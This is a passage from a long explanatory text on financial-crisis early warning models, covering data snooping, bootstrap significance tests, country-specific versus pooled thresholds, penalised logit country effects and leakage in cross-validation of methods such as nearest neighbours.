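The model therefore gave no warning most of the time before most crises, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. It was also little help in predicting where the trouble would start. During 1996 its estimated crisis probability for Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17 percent, about the same as for Argentina and Mexico, which had no crisis in 1997. Brazil and the Philippines were above 30 percent throughout the year.

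However, a crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms and only 24 percent of the other months, so the alarms did carry some information. Berg and Pattillo also ranked the 23 countries by their average estimated crisis probability in 1996 and by how severely each was hit in 1997. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They concluded that currency crises are predictable, "but not very well".

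The evidence on timing is weaker than it seems. A chi-squared test, which measures whether alarms and crises coincide more often than chance would explain, gave a P-value of 0.014 for the out-of-sample forecasts. The test treats the 460 months as independent. The result would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level if those months carried only as much information as 290 independent ones, and successive months in one country overlap enough to reduce the information well below that. No country could supply more than 20 of the 122 pre-crisis months, so these came from at least seven countries but perhaps not many more. The ranking avoids this problem because it uses each country once, although the countries did share a regional crisis.

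The other two models did worse. The Frankel and Rose model originally covered more than 100 developing countries, and its ranking for 1997 had no significant correlation with the actual one. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had studied which of 20 countries suffered most after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. Their equation explained 69 percent of the variation between those countries, but its forecasts explained 1 percent of the variation in 1997. It had seven coefficients for 20 observations. Such an equation would explain 32 percent of the variation on average even if its six explanatory variables had nothing to do with the outcome.

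Berg and Pattillo concluded that carefully fitting a small set of crises is not a promising way to predict the next ones. But fast credit growth, an overvalued exchange rate and a high ratio of broad money to reserves raised the estimated risk of a crisis in all three approaches, even though the approaches covered different countries and periods and defined a crisis differently. The evidence for thresholds on these variables was weaker. A probit model that Berg and Pattillo fitted to the same data generally forecast better than the thresholds, and they found little support for the idea that the risk jumps when an indicator crosses a particular level.

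### Testing whether a signal could be luck

Statisticians can estimate how well useless indicators would have done in a given study and compare the real indicators with that. El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013), in *Predicting financial crises*, did so for currency crises, banking crises, asset-price booms and the European debt crisis. They used a bootstrap, which builds artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. For currency and banking crises it had four steps:

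1. Cut the record of crises into overlapping blocks of 12 months, each covering all countries, and draw blocks at random until they fill a record as long as the original.
2. Assign the countries' crisis histories in this new record to countries at random. Crises are now about as frequent and as clustered as before, but they have no connection with the indicators.
3. Fit the best threshold for every indicator to the artificial crises and note its score.
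4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The P-value of an indicator is the share of artificial records on which it scored at least as well as on the real one.

The third step makes the comparison fair because searching for the best threshold improves an indicator's artificial scores as well as its real score. The P-value therefore already accounts for this search.

Von Schweinitz reports the full results in his dissertation. For currency crises, with data from 1970 to 2003, ten of the 17 indicators were significant at the 5 percent level. If all 17 were useless, one would expect about one. The real exchange rate had the highest score, with a P-value below 0.0005. Multiplying that by 17, to allow for having picked the best of 17 indicators, still gives a value below 0.01. Industrial production and stock prices, which had both failed in Berg and Pattillo's rerun, were also significant.

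El-Shagi and colleagues also tested each set of indicators as a whole. They used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the P-values and tests whether the total is more extreme than chance would produce. A single success in a long list means little. If 17 useless and independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent. For the European debt crisis, only one of the 17 indicators was significant out of sample, and the Fisher test suggested that this could well be due to chance, given how many indicators were tried. For currency and banking crises, the sets as a whole were clearly significant.

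An indicator with a high usefulness score can also have a high P-value. El-Shagi and colleagues measured usefulness on a scale where a perfect indicator of currency or debt crises scores 0.5, so doubling their figures gives relative usefulness at μ = 0.5. After doubling, countries' net foreign assets scored 0.36 as a warning of the European debt crisis, higher than the 0.27 that the real exchange rate scored for currency crises. But the P-value for net foreign assets was 0.97, meaning that artificial series with similar statistical properties nearly always did better.

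Five of the 11 countries in the dataset had crises, all near the end of the period. Countries with low foreign assets throughout tended to be the ones that later had a crisis. For this application, the researchers simulated the indicators instead of reshuffling the crises, and kept each country's average level. Any series with lasting differences between the same countries could score just as well, whether or not it moved before the crisis. Those differences may reflect real vulnerability, but they are no basis for an alarm meant to signal when a crisis is coming.

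A statistically significant effect can also be small. On the doubled scale, a composite of the currency-crisis indicators scored 0.34 in-sample but 0.08 in forecasts for 1996 to 2003, with thresholds refitted as new data came in. The P-value of the forecast score was 0.003, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the composite had lost about three quarters of its apparent usefulness. The composite for banking crises fell less, from 0.35 to 0.25.

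The bootstrap accounts only for the parts of the search that researchers repeat in it. El-Shagi and colleagues repeated the fitting of the thresholds and the weighting of the indicators. They took the lists of indicators, the crisis definitions and the warning windows from earlier studies, whose designers already knew about most of the crises. Choices that the bootstrap doesn't repeat can change the result. When El-Shagi and colleagues fitted the thresholds by the noise-to-signal ratio instead of usefulness, the P-value of the in-sample composite for banking crises rose from 0.002 to 0.22, so it was no longer significant.

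### The reality check

A more general defence is to test the whole search. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw conclusions. He considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. His test checks whether the best model found in a search is really better than a simple benchmark, such as never raising the alarm.

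To check whether the best model won by luck, a researcher calculates how much every model she tried improved on the benchmark and notes the largest improvement. She then resamples the history many times. For each resample, she recalculates every model's improvement, subtracts its original improvement so that no model has a true advantage, and notes the largest result. If many of these maxima match or exceed the original one, the best model could easily have been the luckiest of a useless group. Each resample uses the same periods for every model, so the test also accounts for how similar the models are.

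In the example with ten crises and ten calm episodes, an indicator tested alone must score at least 0.6 to be significant at the 5 percent level, because useless indicators reach 0.5 more than 5 percent of the time. The best of 15 independent indicators must score at least 0.8 to meet the same standard.

Such a strict standard can also reject useful indicators. The informative indicator from the previous section had its highest readings before half of the crises and was random for the rest. With ten crises, its fitted cut-off reaches 0.6 about 45 percent of the time, but it reaches 0.8 only 3.5 percent of the time. A test that properly allows for a search through 15 indicators would therefore nearly always reject it, even though it can catch half of all crises without a false alarm. With 40 crises, the standard for the best of 15 falls to 0.375, and the same kind of indicator always passes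 because it never scores below 0.5.

The other difficulty is that the list of models has to be complete, because leaving out the failures makes the test too lenient. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* came close to a complete list for share-trading rules. Sullivan, Timmermann and White took 26 rules from an earlier study, added many more to represent the full range investors had drawn from, and tested them on 100 years of daily prices. Nobody has a comparable record of all the crisis models that economists have tried and abandoned.

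### Fixing the variables in advance

Researchers can also reduce false success without resampling by trying fewer indicators and thresholds. In the ten-crisis example, testing one indicator chosen on economic grounds, instead of 15, lowers the average false score from 0.51 to 0.23. Fixing the threshold in advance as well lowers the average to zero.

Requiring an economic reason for each indicator limits the search less than it seems to. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart chose their 15 candidates partly on theoretical grounds, and theory could have justified others. Berg and Pattillo added two variables that the literature had treated as important before 1997, the current account and the ratio of broad money to reserves, and the model then caught 32 percent of pre-crisis months out of sample instead of 25 percent. They also tested the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves in the Frankel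 and Rose model, but admitted that this went against the spirit of the exercise, because most of the interest in that ratio came after the Asian crisis. Even a variable chosen on theoretical grounds may have been included because past crises taught economists that it mattered.

### Searching the test data

Inoue and Kilian argue that out-of-sample testing doesn't remove the need for these corrections. A model that fits old crises by luck should fail on new ones, but a researcher who has seen its out-of-sample score can change a variable and test again. After a few rounds, she has fitted the model to the test data too.

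Trying many indicators produces as much false success out-of-sample as it does in-sample. Suppose an economist holds back five crises and five calm episodes to test indicators whose thresholds she has already fixed. Each indicator is above its threshold in five of the ten episodes. A useless indicator has a 10 percent chance of scoring 0.6 or more. If she tests 15 independent useless indicators and reports the best, the chance that it scores at least 0.6 is 80 percent, and she can still truthfully call the result out-of-sample.

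Berg and Pattillo came across a case like this in a model that Aaron Tornell presented in 1998. It was much like the one he had built with Sachs and Velasco, except for several apparently small changes he had made after the Asian crisis. Fitted only to the crises of 1994–95, the new model forecast those of 1997 well, while the original had failed. Bussière and Mulder later applied Tornell's model to 1998, and it performed poorly. The split between fitting data and test data can also become part of the search. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that repeating a test with different lengths of the estimation period may amount to data snooping.

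Inoue and Kilian go further and argue that in-sample tests are often the better choice. Both kinds of test are equally reliable if the researcher adjusts the standard of significance for the search, but in-sample tests use all the data, and holding data back makes it harder to detect a real relationship. A sound model may therefore look good in-sample and poor out-of-sample because the out-of-sample test is too weak. In the version published in 2005, they conclude that data mining does not plausibly explain why in-sample tests find predictability more often.

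In the results on the Asian crisis, the share of pre-crisis months caught fell from 41 to 25 percent. If the out-of-sample months came from about seven independent crises, the margin of error is around 36 percentage points, so the 16-point fall alone cannot prove that the original model was overfitted.

But their theory applies to large samples and a relationship that stays the same over time, and neither condition holds for financial crises. Berg and Pattillo wanted an out-of-sample test partly because the causes of crises may change, which no correction for searching can detect. Researchers also can't adjust the standard of significance properly without knowing how many specifications they and others have tried. Berg and Pattillo concluded that only crises that occur after a model has been designed are a tough enough test. New banking crises are infrequent in rich countries, and the data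 of Beutel and colleagues contain only one after the 2007–09 wave.

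## Should each country have its own threshold, or should countries be pooled?

A single country usually provides only one or two crises for fitting a threshold. For example, the 22 banking crises in the data of Beutel and colleagues come from 15 countries. Pooling enlarges the sample by estimating one model or threshold from the crises of many countries or eras together, but it assumes that the same indicator reading signals the same danger everywhere.

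### A country with one crisis

Suppose a country has had one crisis and many calm periods, and an economist fits a cut-off to a useless indicator. The best cut-off is always the reading before the crisis. It catches the only crisis, and its false-alarm rate is the share of calm periods with a higher reading. Because the indicator is useless, the crisis reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of calm readings, so this share averages one half. The best score at μ = 0.5 therefore averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, however many calm periods the record contains.

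An analyst who tries 15 independent indicators on a single crisis should expect to find one with a nearly perfect record, even if all 15 are useless. She will keep the indicator with the smallest share of calm readings above its crisis reading. For a useless indicator, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the smallest of 15 such shares averages 1/16. The best score, meaning the share of calm readings below the crisis reading, therefore averages 15/16, or about 0.94, and it exceeds 0.9 in 79 percent of such searches.

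A second crisis helps, but not enough. With unlimited calm periods, the average best scores are:

| Crises used for fitting | One useless indicator | Best of 15 useless indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The last row overstates the benefit of pooling because it treats the 22 crises as independent, which they are not. Even so, no country in a typical European sample has more than two crises, which is too few to distinguish a good indicator from a lucky one.

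### Why one cut-off may not suit every country

The argument for separate thresholds is that financial systems differ. Two countries may both have private credit equal to 120 percent of GDP, but in one the ratio has been stable for decades and banks fund their loans with customer deposits, while in the other it has doubled in ten years and banks rely on short-term loans from abroad. A shared threshold of 110 percent would trigger the same warning in both countries.

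*The Role of Heterogeneity in Early Warning Systems for Sovereign Debt Crises* (Fuertes and Kalotychou, 2005) gives further reasons why one model may not fit all countries. Indicators of foreign trade may matter more in a country whose economy is open or that has few capital controls. Colonial history, the type of government and other features that are hard to measure may explain why one country defaults while another with similar economic figures keeps paying.

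Economists can remove some of these differences by measuring an indicator against the country's own past. The credit-to-GDP gap, for example, is the distance between a country's credit ratio and its long-run trend. But the best threshold may still vary between countries. Ferrari and Pirovano (2016), in *Does one size fit all at all times?*, studied 14 EU countries and found that the best common threshold on the credit gap was 5.62 percentage points. Their method set the threshold at 2.29 for one country and 12.46 for another. The lower threshold caught both of the first country's crises, whereas the common one largely missed the later crisis. In the other country, the higher threshold produced fewer false alarms without missing more pre-crisis quarters. These are in-sample results for two countries the researchers chose as illustrations.

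### One percentile for every country

The signals approach of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart offers a compromise, because it applies the same percentile to each country's own record. If credit growth in one country has mostly been between 1 and 5 percent, its threshold may be 4 percent. In a country where growth has often reached 30 percent, the threshold may be 22 percent. The thresholds differ, but economists estimate only one number, the percentile, using the crises of all the countries.

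This method also ignores lasting differences between countries, such as those that gave net foreign assets a misleading score in El-Shagi and colleagues' work. That is an advantage if the purpose is to decide when to issue a warning.

The disadvantage is that the alarm goes off equally often in every country. In 300 months of data, a cut-off at the 80th percentile produces 60 months of alarms, whether the country had three crises or none:

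- A country with no crisis has 60 false alarms.
- A country with one crisis has 24 pre-crisis months if the warning window is 24 months long, so at least 36 of its alarms are false.
- A country with three crises has 72 pre-crisis months if the windows do not overlap, so the alarm misses at least 12 of them.

This kind of alarm can therefore indicate that a country's risk is higher than usual, but not that it is higher than its neighbours' risk.

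*Predicting sovereign debt crises* (Dawood, Horsewood and Strobel, 2017) describes a rule by Casu and colleagues that avoids the fixed quota. The alarm goes off when an indicator is a certain number of standard deviations away from its long-run mean. The economist still estimates only one number for all countries, but the share of time with an alarm depends on how the indicator behaves. An indicator that follows a sine wave never rises more than 1.41 standard deviations above its mean, so a threshold at 1.5 would never produce an alarm. If the indicator is usually flat but occasionally surges, it would exceed the same threshold during each surge.

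### Country effects in a logit model

In a logit model, giving each country its own intercept, called a country effect, is equivalent to giving it its own threshold. A pooled logit model with one indicator x computes the probability of a crisis from a + bx, with the same a and b for every country. A model with country effects replaces a with a separate intercept aᵢ for each country i. If the alarm goes off when aᵢ + bx exceeds k, it goes off when x exceeds (k − aᵢ)/b, so a country with a higher intercept has a lower threshold. If b is 0.1 per percentage point of credit, raising the intercept by 1 lowers the threshold by 10 points.

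A country's intercept can't be estimated if the country has never had a crisis. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the observed history most probable. When every year was calm, lowering the intercept always makes that history more probable, because it brings the estimated crisis probability closer to zero. The best intercept is therefore minus infinity, which makes the country's crisis probability zero regardless of credit, and its data contribute nothing to the estimate of b. In practice, researchers leave such countries out.

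Ordinary country effects remove a large part of the data. *Penalized maximum likelihood estimation of logit-based early warning systems* (Pigini, 2021) covers 129 countries from 1982 to 2017. Ordinary country effects would have left only 67 of them and raised the share of crisis years from 7 to about 10 percent. Fuertes and Kalotychou kept only 53 of 96 countries in their model with ordinary country effects. An economist who drops the countries without a crisis cannot forecast a first crisis and loses the cases that might show how countries avoid one.

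Penalised likelihood solves this problem by adding a term that makes extreme coefficients costly. Pigini uses a version that the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993. Its effect is easiest to see if the intercept is the only coefficient. For a country with y crisis years out of T, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the crisis probability as y/T. Firth's method gives

(y + ½) / (T + 1),

as if the record contained an additional half-year of crisis and half-year of calm. A country with no crisis in 36 years then has an estimated probability of 0.5/37, or 1.4 percent, instead of zero. For a country with three crisis years the estimate rises only from 8.3 to 9.5 percent. Every country has a finite intercept and stays in the data.

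Pigini compared the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crisis year a higher crisis probability than a randomly chosen calm year. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the data used to fit them, the pooled logit scored 0.694 and the penalised model with country effects scored 0.877. At cut-offs where each model gave false alarms in about a tenth of calm years, the pooled model identified 35 percent of crisis years and the penalised model identified 58 percent.

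She then tested the models on later years. She estimated them on data through 2006 to forecast 2007, added the data for 2007 to forecast 2008, and so on. The penalised model did better in five of the eight years in which at least one country was in crisis, but it matters a great deal which five they were:

| Year | Countries in crisis | Of these, newly in crisis | Pooled logit | Penalised country effects |
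|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 2008 | 7 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2009 | 8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 2010 | 6 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 2011 | 5 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 2012 | 3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 2014 | 3 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2015 | 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The pooled model did better in every year when most of the crises were new. The penalised model did better when all or nearly all of the crises had continued from the year before. This is probably because the latest data raise the intercept of any country that has just had a crisis year. That makes it easy to forecast that the crisis will continue, but an early warning is supposed to come before a crisis starts.

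Pigini also estimated models that include whether the country was in crisis the year before, which allowed her to forecast new crises separately. The test years had ten new crises. The model with penalised country effects did better than the pooled model in 2009 and 2014, which had three of them, and worse in 2007 and 2008, which had the other seven. Weighting each year by its number of new crises gives an average score of 0.64 for the pooled model and 0.57 for the penalised one. Ten crises are too few to show that pooling is better, but they offer no support for the large advantage that country effects had in-sample.

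Her simulations suggest one reason for caution when crises are very rare. She generated data in which countries differed and the true effect of the indicator was 1. With 50 countries, ten years each and events in about 15 percent of cases, the penalised estimate was too low by 0.02 on average, and the pooled estimate by 0.12. When events occurred in only about 3 percent of cases, the penalised estimate was too low by 0.13 and the pooled estimate by 0.05. With 20 years per country, the two were about equally accurate.

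### Which model fits and which forecasts

The most direct comparison comes from government debt crises in poorer countries, which are much more common than banking crises in rich ones. Fuertes and Kalotychou studied 96 developing economies from 1983 to 2002. They counted a country as in default in any year when its arrears rose by more than 2.26 percent of its external debt, or when it rescheduled more debt than any fall in its arrears explained. This gave 175 episodes. The models estimated the probability of a default in the current year or the following two.

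They began with 24 indicators of each country's economy and kept 13, including external debt relative to GDP, trade relative to GDP and the share of debt owed to official lenders. They fitted 15 models. The simplest was a pooled logit with 14 coefficients. Others had a separate intercept for each country, or varied both intercepts and slopes between countries, so the same rise in debt could be more dangerous in one country than in another.

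The more flexible models were clearly better on the data used to estimate them. Fuertes and Kalotychou ranked the models by two standard criteria that reward fit and penalize each coefficient. The simple pooled logit came twelfth by the more lenient criterion and tenth by the stricter one. The top two models by the stricter criterion let both intercepts and slopes vary by country. A statistical test also firmly rejected the assumption that all countries had the same intercept, and lasting differences between countries accounted for an estimated 63 percent of the variation that the indicators left unexplained.

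For the forecasts, they fitted each model on 12 years of data, forecast the next year, and moved the 12 years forward, which produced forecasts for 1996 to 2000. They scored these with the frequency-weighted loss, among other measures. Their losses at μ = 0.8 translate into the following values of relative usefulness:

| Model | In-sample rank out of 15 (stricter criterion) | Relative usefulness out-of-sample |
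|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 10 | 0.27 |
| Separate logit for each of four regions, with its own indicators | 14 | 0.35 |
| Country intercepts drawn from a common distribution | 3 | 0.19 |
| Separately estimated country intercepts | 9 | −0.15 |
| Intercepts and slopes that vary by country | 2 | −0.35 |

A policymaker with these preferences would have done better by always sounding the alarm than by using the model that fit second best of the 15. Both in-sample criteria penalise complexity, but far too lightly to identify which models would forecast well. The regional model had the best score on this measure, though its lead over the pooled logit was not statistically significant.

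Fuertes and Kalotychou think the most likely explanation is that pooling makes the estimates less uncertain, and that this helps more than ignoring the differences between countries hurts. The differences are real, but nobody can measure them well enough with fewer than 20 annual observations per country. The debt data of developing countries are also noisy, and a flexible model is more likely to fit the noise.

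The comparison has some weaknesses. Fuertes and Kalotychou chose the 13 indicators by how well they worked in a pooled logit, which may have favoured that model. All the models also used information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. A model that forecast 1996 was fitted to outcomes for 1995, which depended on whether a country defaulted at any time up to 1997. The later information is unlikely to have caused the flexible models' poor results, since the other models used it too.

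The pooled model was also inaccurate, misclassifying 27 percent of cases when both types of error counted equally. Simply assuming that no country would enter or leave default was wrong in only 20 percent. Among countries that had not been in default the year before, the pooled model was wrong in 32.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.5 percent if it had never issued a warning. It did better at μ = 0.8, where its relative usefulness for these new defaults was again 0.27.

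Older studies of banking crises gave similar results. Pigini cites work by Davis and Karim in which a logit model fitted to many countries predicted crises better than country-specific signals, both in-sample and out-of-sample. According to Ferrari and Pirovano, Davis and Karim still concluded that a pooled model cannot replace close surveillance of each country.

### Pooling by region

Pooling countries by region is a reasonable compromise, because neighbouring countries often have similar economies and a region has more crises than a single country. In Fuertes and Kalotychou's data, differences within regions were mostly smaller than those across the whole sample. The coefficient on external debt was 23.0 in Asia and 5.2 in the group of Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, so the same increase in debt seemed much more dangerous in Asia.

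Useful indicators may also differ by region. Dawood and colleagues compared crisis years with normal years in 38 economies between 1980 and 2012. In Asia and Latin America, indicators of foreign trade and finance differed most clearly, while in Africa domestic conditions mattered more. In developed countries, only measures of debt exposure stood out. The two indicators that worked in most regions were a rise in global lending rates and a loss of foreign exchange reserves.

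But splitting the data by region brings back the problem of small samples. Comparing a long list of indicators in four regions produces some regional differences by chance alone, and choosing separate indicators for each region means searching the list four times. The forecasts for 1996 to 2000 suggest that this need not ruin the model when there are 175 episodes. With 22 banking crises, even an equal split would leave five or six per region, and several would belong to the same wave. Geography may also be the wrong way to group countries, since two countries with large mortgage markets on different continents may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

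### Country thresholds in Europe

Ferrari and Pirovano tried to give each country its own threshold without relying on its crises alone. Their 14 countries had 19 crises, with two each in five countries and one each in the other nine. For each of 14 indicators, such as the credit gap and house price growth, they estimated a normal level for every country and an average rise before crises common to all. They then searched for the best threshold within a range around these levels. A country whose indicator is usually high therefore has a higher threshold, but the size of the rise that counts as dangerous is estimated from all 19 crises.

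In a further version, the normal level also changed with economic growth, inflation, interest rates and share prices. The threshold could then move from quarter to quarter. The average relative usefulness across the 14 indicators, in-sample and with the rate-based loss, was as follows:

| Threshold | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all countries | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted for the country's normal level | 0.38 | 0.12 |
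| Also adjusted for economic conditions | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Adjusting the threshold for the country alone helped little. At μ = 0.5, it reduced the average missed-crisis rate from 39 to 26 percent but raised the false-alarm rate from 27 to 36 percent, and at μ = 0.7 the average score was slightly lower than with a common threshold. Adjusting for economic conditions produced most of the gain, but it is unclear whether that gain would hold for new crises.

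In a test they describe as out-of-sample, Ferrari and Pirovano randomly assigned each observation to an estimation half or an evaluation half, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the scores. At μ = 0.5, the fully adjusted thresholds scored 0.38 and the common ones 0.30, so the adjusted thresholds kept most of their advantage.

However, their design assigns individual quarters, rather than whole crises, to the two halves of the sample. A pre-crisis window has eight quarters, and the chance that all eight land in the evaluation half is 1 in 256. Nearly every draw therefore fitted the threshold to some of the quarters before a crisis and tested it on the others. Since credit and house prices change slowly, the test quarters were almost copies of quarters already used for fitting. The same applies to the calm quarters used to estimate each country's normal level. The test shows that the thresholds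 are not very sensitive to which quarters are included, but not how they would perform on a country's next crisis. To test that, Ferrari and Pirovano would have had to leave out entire crises, preferably all those of 2007 and 2008 together, which made up 12 of their 19.

Basing a threshold on a country's own record also risks treating whatever is usual there as safe. If credit has been far above trend for much of that record, the country's estimated normal level will be high, and so will its threshold. The higher threshold is appropriate if the country's financial system can carry more debt than others, but not if the country has just been lucky during a long boom.

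### Pooling across eras

Economists can also enlarge the sample by going further back in time. A longer record contains more crises per country, which makes it more practical to give each country its own intercept. Pigini points to a study by Schularick and Taylor that covers 1870 to 2008. Every country in it had at least one crisis year, so they could include country intercepts without losing any countries, and the model with these intercepts predicted crises much better than the pooled version.

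Adding older crises to the sample assumes that they had the same causes as recent ones. A banker in 1890 worked under the gold standard, usually without deposit insurance, and could not sell mortgages to investors on the other side of the world. If a credit ratio of 60 percent was dangerous then and one of 120 percent is dangerous now, a threshold fitted to both periods may suit neither. Measuring credit by its recent growth or its distance from trend reduces this problem, but the effect of a credit boom may also have changed.

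Even within a few decades, the estimates can vary a lot. Fuertes and Kalotychou fitted a separate model to each year from 1984 to 2000, and the coefficient on GDP growth ranged from −18 to 18. A test could not reject the possibility that all the coefficients were the same every year, so chance alone may explain why growth appeared to protect countries in some years and endanger them in others. Averaging the yearly coefficients gave forecasts about as good as those of the pooled logit on most measures, while models in which the coefficients changed over time for each country gave poor forecasts. Defaults did become less common, falling from 33 percent of country-years in 1984–95 to 23 percent in 1996–2002. Such a change affects the best probability threshold even if the indicators work as before.

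Beutel and colleagues found that their forecasts of banking crises got worse when they dropped data from the 1970s, even though many countries still controlled lending and capital flows in that decade. The 1970s accounted for three of their 13 crises from before the global financial crisis. Losing three of so few crises, along with the decade's calm years, apparently hurt the forecasts more than mixing the two eras did. This supports going back one decade further, but is little evidence for or against going back a century.

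### Partial pooling

An economist can use partial pooling, a compromise between a common threshold and fully separate ones. She starts from the common threshold and moves each country's threshold toward the value that fits that country best, going further when the country provides more evidence.

Suppose the common threshold on the credit gap is 6 points. The right thresholds for individual countries differ from it with a standard deviation of 3 points. A threshold fitted to one crisis in one country has a typical error of 6 points, and its expected squared error falls in proportion to the number of crises. The best weight on a country's own estimate is then

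w = n / (n + 6²/3²) = n / (n + 4),

where n is the number of crises in that country. If the threshold that best fits the country is 14, its partially pooled threshold is 6 + w × (14 − 6):

| Crises in the country | Weight on its own estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 11.7 |

A country without a crisis gets the common threshold, so it can stay in the data. With one crisis, the typical error is 6 points for the country's own threshold, 3 for the common one and 2.7 for the partially pooled one. In this example, a country would need more than four crises before its own threshold became more accurate than the common one. Fitted thresholds improve more slowly with additional crises than the example assumes, which is a reason to set each country's threshold even closer to the common one.

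The method works only if the economist has a reasonable idea of how much the right thresholds differ between countries, and she has to estimate this from the same few crises. Suppose she believes that they vary with a standard deviation of 6 points when the true figure is 3. She then gives a country with one crisis a weight of one half and sets its threshold at 10. Her typical error is now 3.4 points, which is larger than if she had used the same threshold for every country.

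Penalised likelihood resembles partial pooling but pulls the estimates toward a different value. In the simple case above, Firth's method adds half a year of crisis and half a year of calm to each country's record, which moves every country's probability toward 50 percent rather than toward the average of the other countries. This prevents infinite intercepts but uses almost no information from other countries. A model whose country intercepts come from a common distribution does use that information, provided the forecasts include each country's own estimated intercept. Pigini's random-effects forecasts apparently omitted these intercepts, because they scored exactly the same as the pooled forecasts in her simulations. They therefore do not test partial pooling.

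## Does cross-validation show how good a threshold really is?

Pooling provides more crises for fitting a threshold, but the threshold's score on those same crises is still an in-sample score. New crises would be the best test, but they are too rare to wait for. Economists usually use cross-validation instead. The economist hides part of her data, fits the model to the rest and tests it on the hidden part, then repeats this until she has hidden every observation once. This works well when the observations are independent. Quarterly crisis observations are not, so cross-validation can give a nearly perfect score to a model that contains no information about crises.

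### How cross-validation works

The standard version, which Holopainen and Sarlin used, is called K-fold cross-validation. K is the number of parts, usually ten:

1. Assign the observations at random to K folds of about equal size.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit the model to the other folds, and choose the best threshold on those folds too.
3. Apply the model and its threshold, unchanged, to the fold set aside, and count the correct alarms, false alarms, missed crises and correct silences.
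4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been the test fold once. Add up the counts and compute the usefulness from the total.

The economist must choose the threshold in step 2, without looking at the test fold. In the invented readings from earlier, credit stood 16, 14, 12, 6 and 1 points above trend before five crises, and the highest readings in ten calm episodes were 11, 9 and 8. The best-fitting alarm, at 12 or more, scored 0.6. To cross-validate it, the economist leaves out one episode at a time and refits the threshold to the other 14. Without the crisis at 16 or the one at 14, the best threshold is still 12, so the alarm catches the missing crisis. Without the crisis at 12, the best threshold rises to 14, so the alarm misses that crisis. It also misses the crises at 6 and 1, and no calm episode triggers it when left out. The cross-validated score is therefore two crises out of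 five, or 0.4.

Suppose the economist had instead picked the threshold of 12 using all 15 episodes and split the data afterwards. She would have applied the same threshold to every fold and got 0.6 again, which is the in-sample score.

### Neighbouring quarters of the same crisis

In that example each crisis was a single observation. In real data a crisis usually has eight pre-crisis quarters, and step 1 scatters them between training and test folds, as Ferrari and Pirovano's random halves did. Statisticians call this leakage, because the training data then contain information about the test cases.

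A nearest-neighbour model benefits most from cross-validation. It estimates the probability that a quarter precedes a crisis by finding the k training quarters with the most similar readings and taking the share of them that preceded one. With k = 2, the estimate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Holopainen and Sarlin use a frequency-weighted loss with μ = 0.8, which makes an alarm worthwhile at any probability above 20 percent, so a single pre-crisis neighbour is enough to trigger one.

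Suppose a country has had one crisis, with eight pre-crisis quarters and 92 calm quarters, and the model's only indicator is the calendar date. The date has no economic content, and nobody could use it to forecast the next crisis, but it scores well in cross-validation. For the quarter eight quarters before the crisis, the two adjacent quarters are both in the training folds about 81 percent of the time. Both are pre-crisis quarters, so the model estimates a probability of 100 percent. Even at the start of the window, 12 quarters before the crisis, one of the two adjacent quarters is normally a pre-crisis one, which is enough for an alarm. The model will usually flag all eight pre-crisis quarters. Its typical mistake is a false alarm in the last calm quarter before the window, which is next to a pre-crisis quarter. With eight correct alarms and one false one, its relative usefulness is 0.97.

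If the economist instead holds back all eight quarters together, the training data contain no pre-crisis quarter. The estimated probability is zero everywhere, so the alarm never goes off and the usefulness is 0.

Real indicators change so slowly that they can work much like a date, and the values of 14 of them together nearly identify one country at one time. A nearest-neighbour model can use them to match observations from the same episode without having learned anything about what makes a financial system fragile. A logit model has only one weight per indicator and can't easily memorise individual episodes, so leakage helps it less.

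### Twelve methods and fifteen crises

Holopainen and Sarlin ran the best-known comparison of this kind. Their data covered 15 EU countries from 1976 to 2014, with 15 banking crises and 14 indicators. They compared 12 methods, including the signal method (which sets a threshold on a single indicator), logit models and machine learning. The machine learning methods included neural networks, support vector machines (which can draw a curved boundary between pre-crisis and calm quarters) and random forests (which average many decision trees).

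They tested each method by ten-fold cross-validation with randomly assigned quarters. They also ran a recursive evaluation, in which they re-estimated every model each quarter from 2005 and applied it to that quarter. The table gives relative usefulness for some of the methods, for a combined model that averages the probabilities of all 12, and for the mean of the 12 separate scores:

| Method | Cross-validation | Recursive | Recursive, unknown outcomes removed | Recursive, resampled data |
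|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 2) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Logit | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Signal method (one indicator) | 0.06 | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
| Combined model | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Mean score of the 12 methods | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

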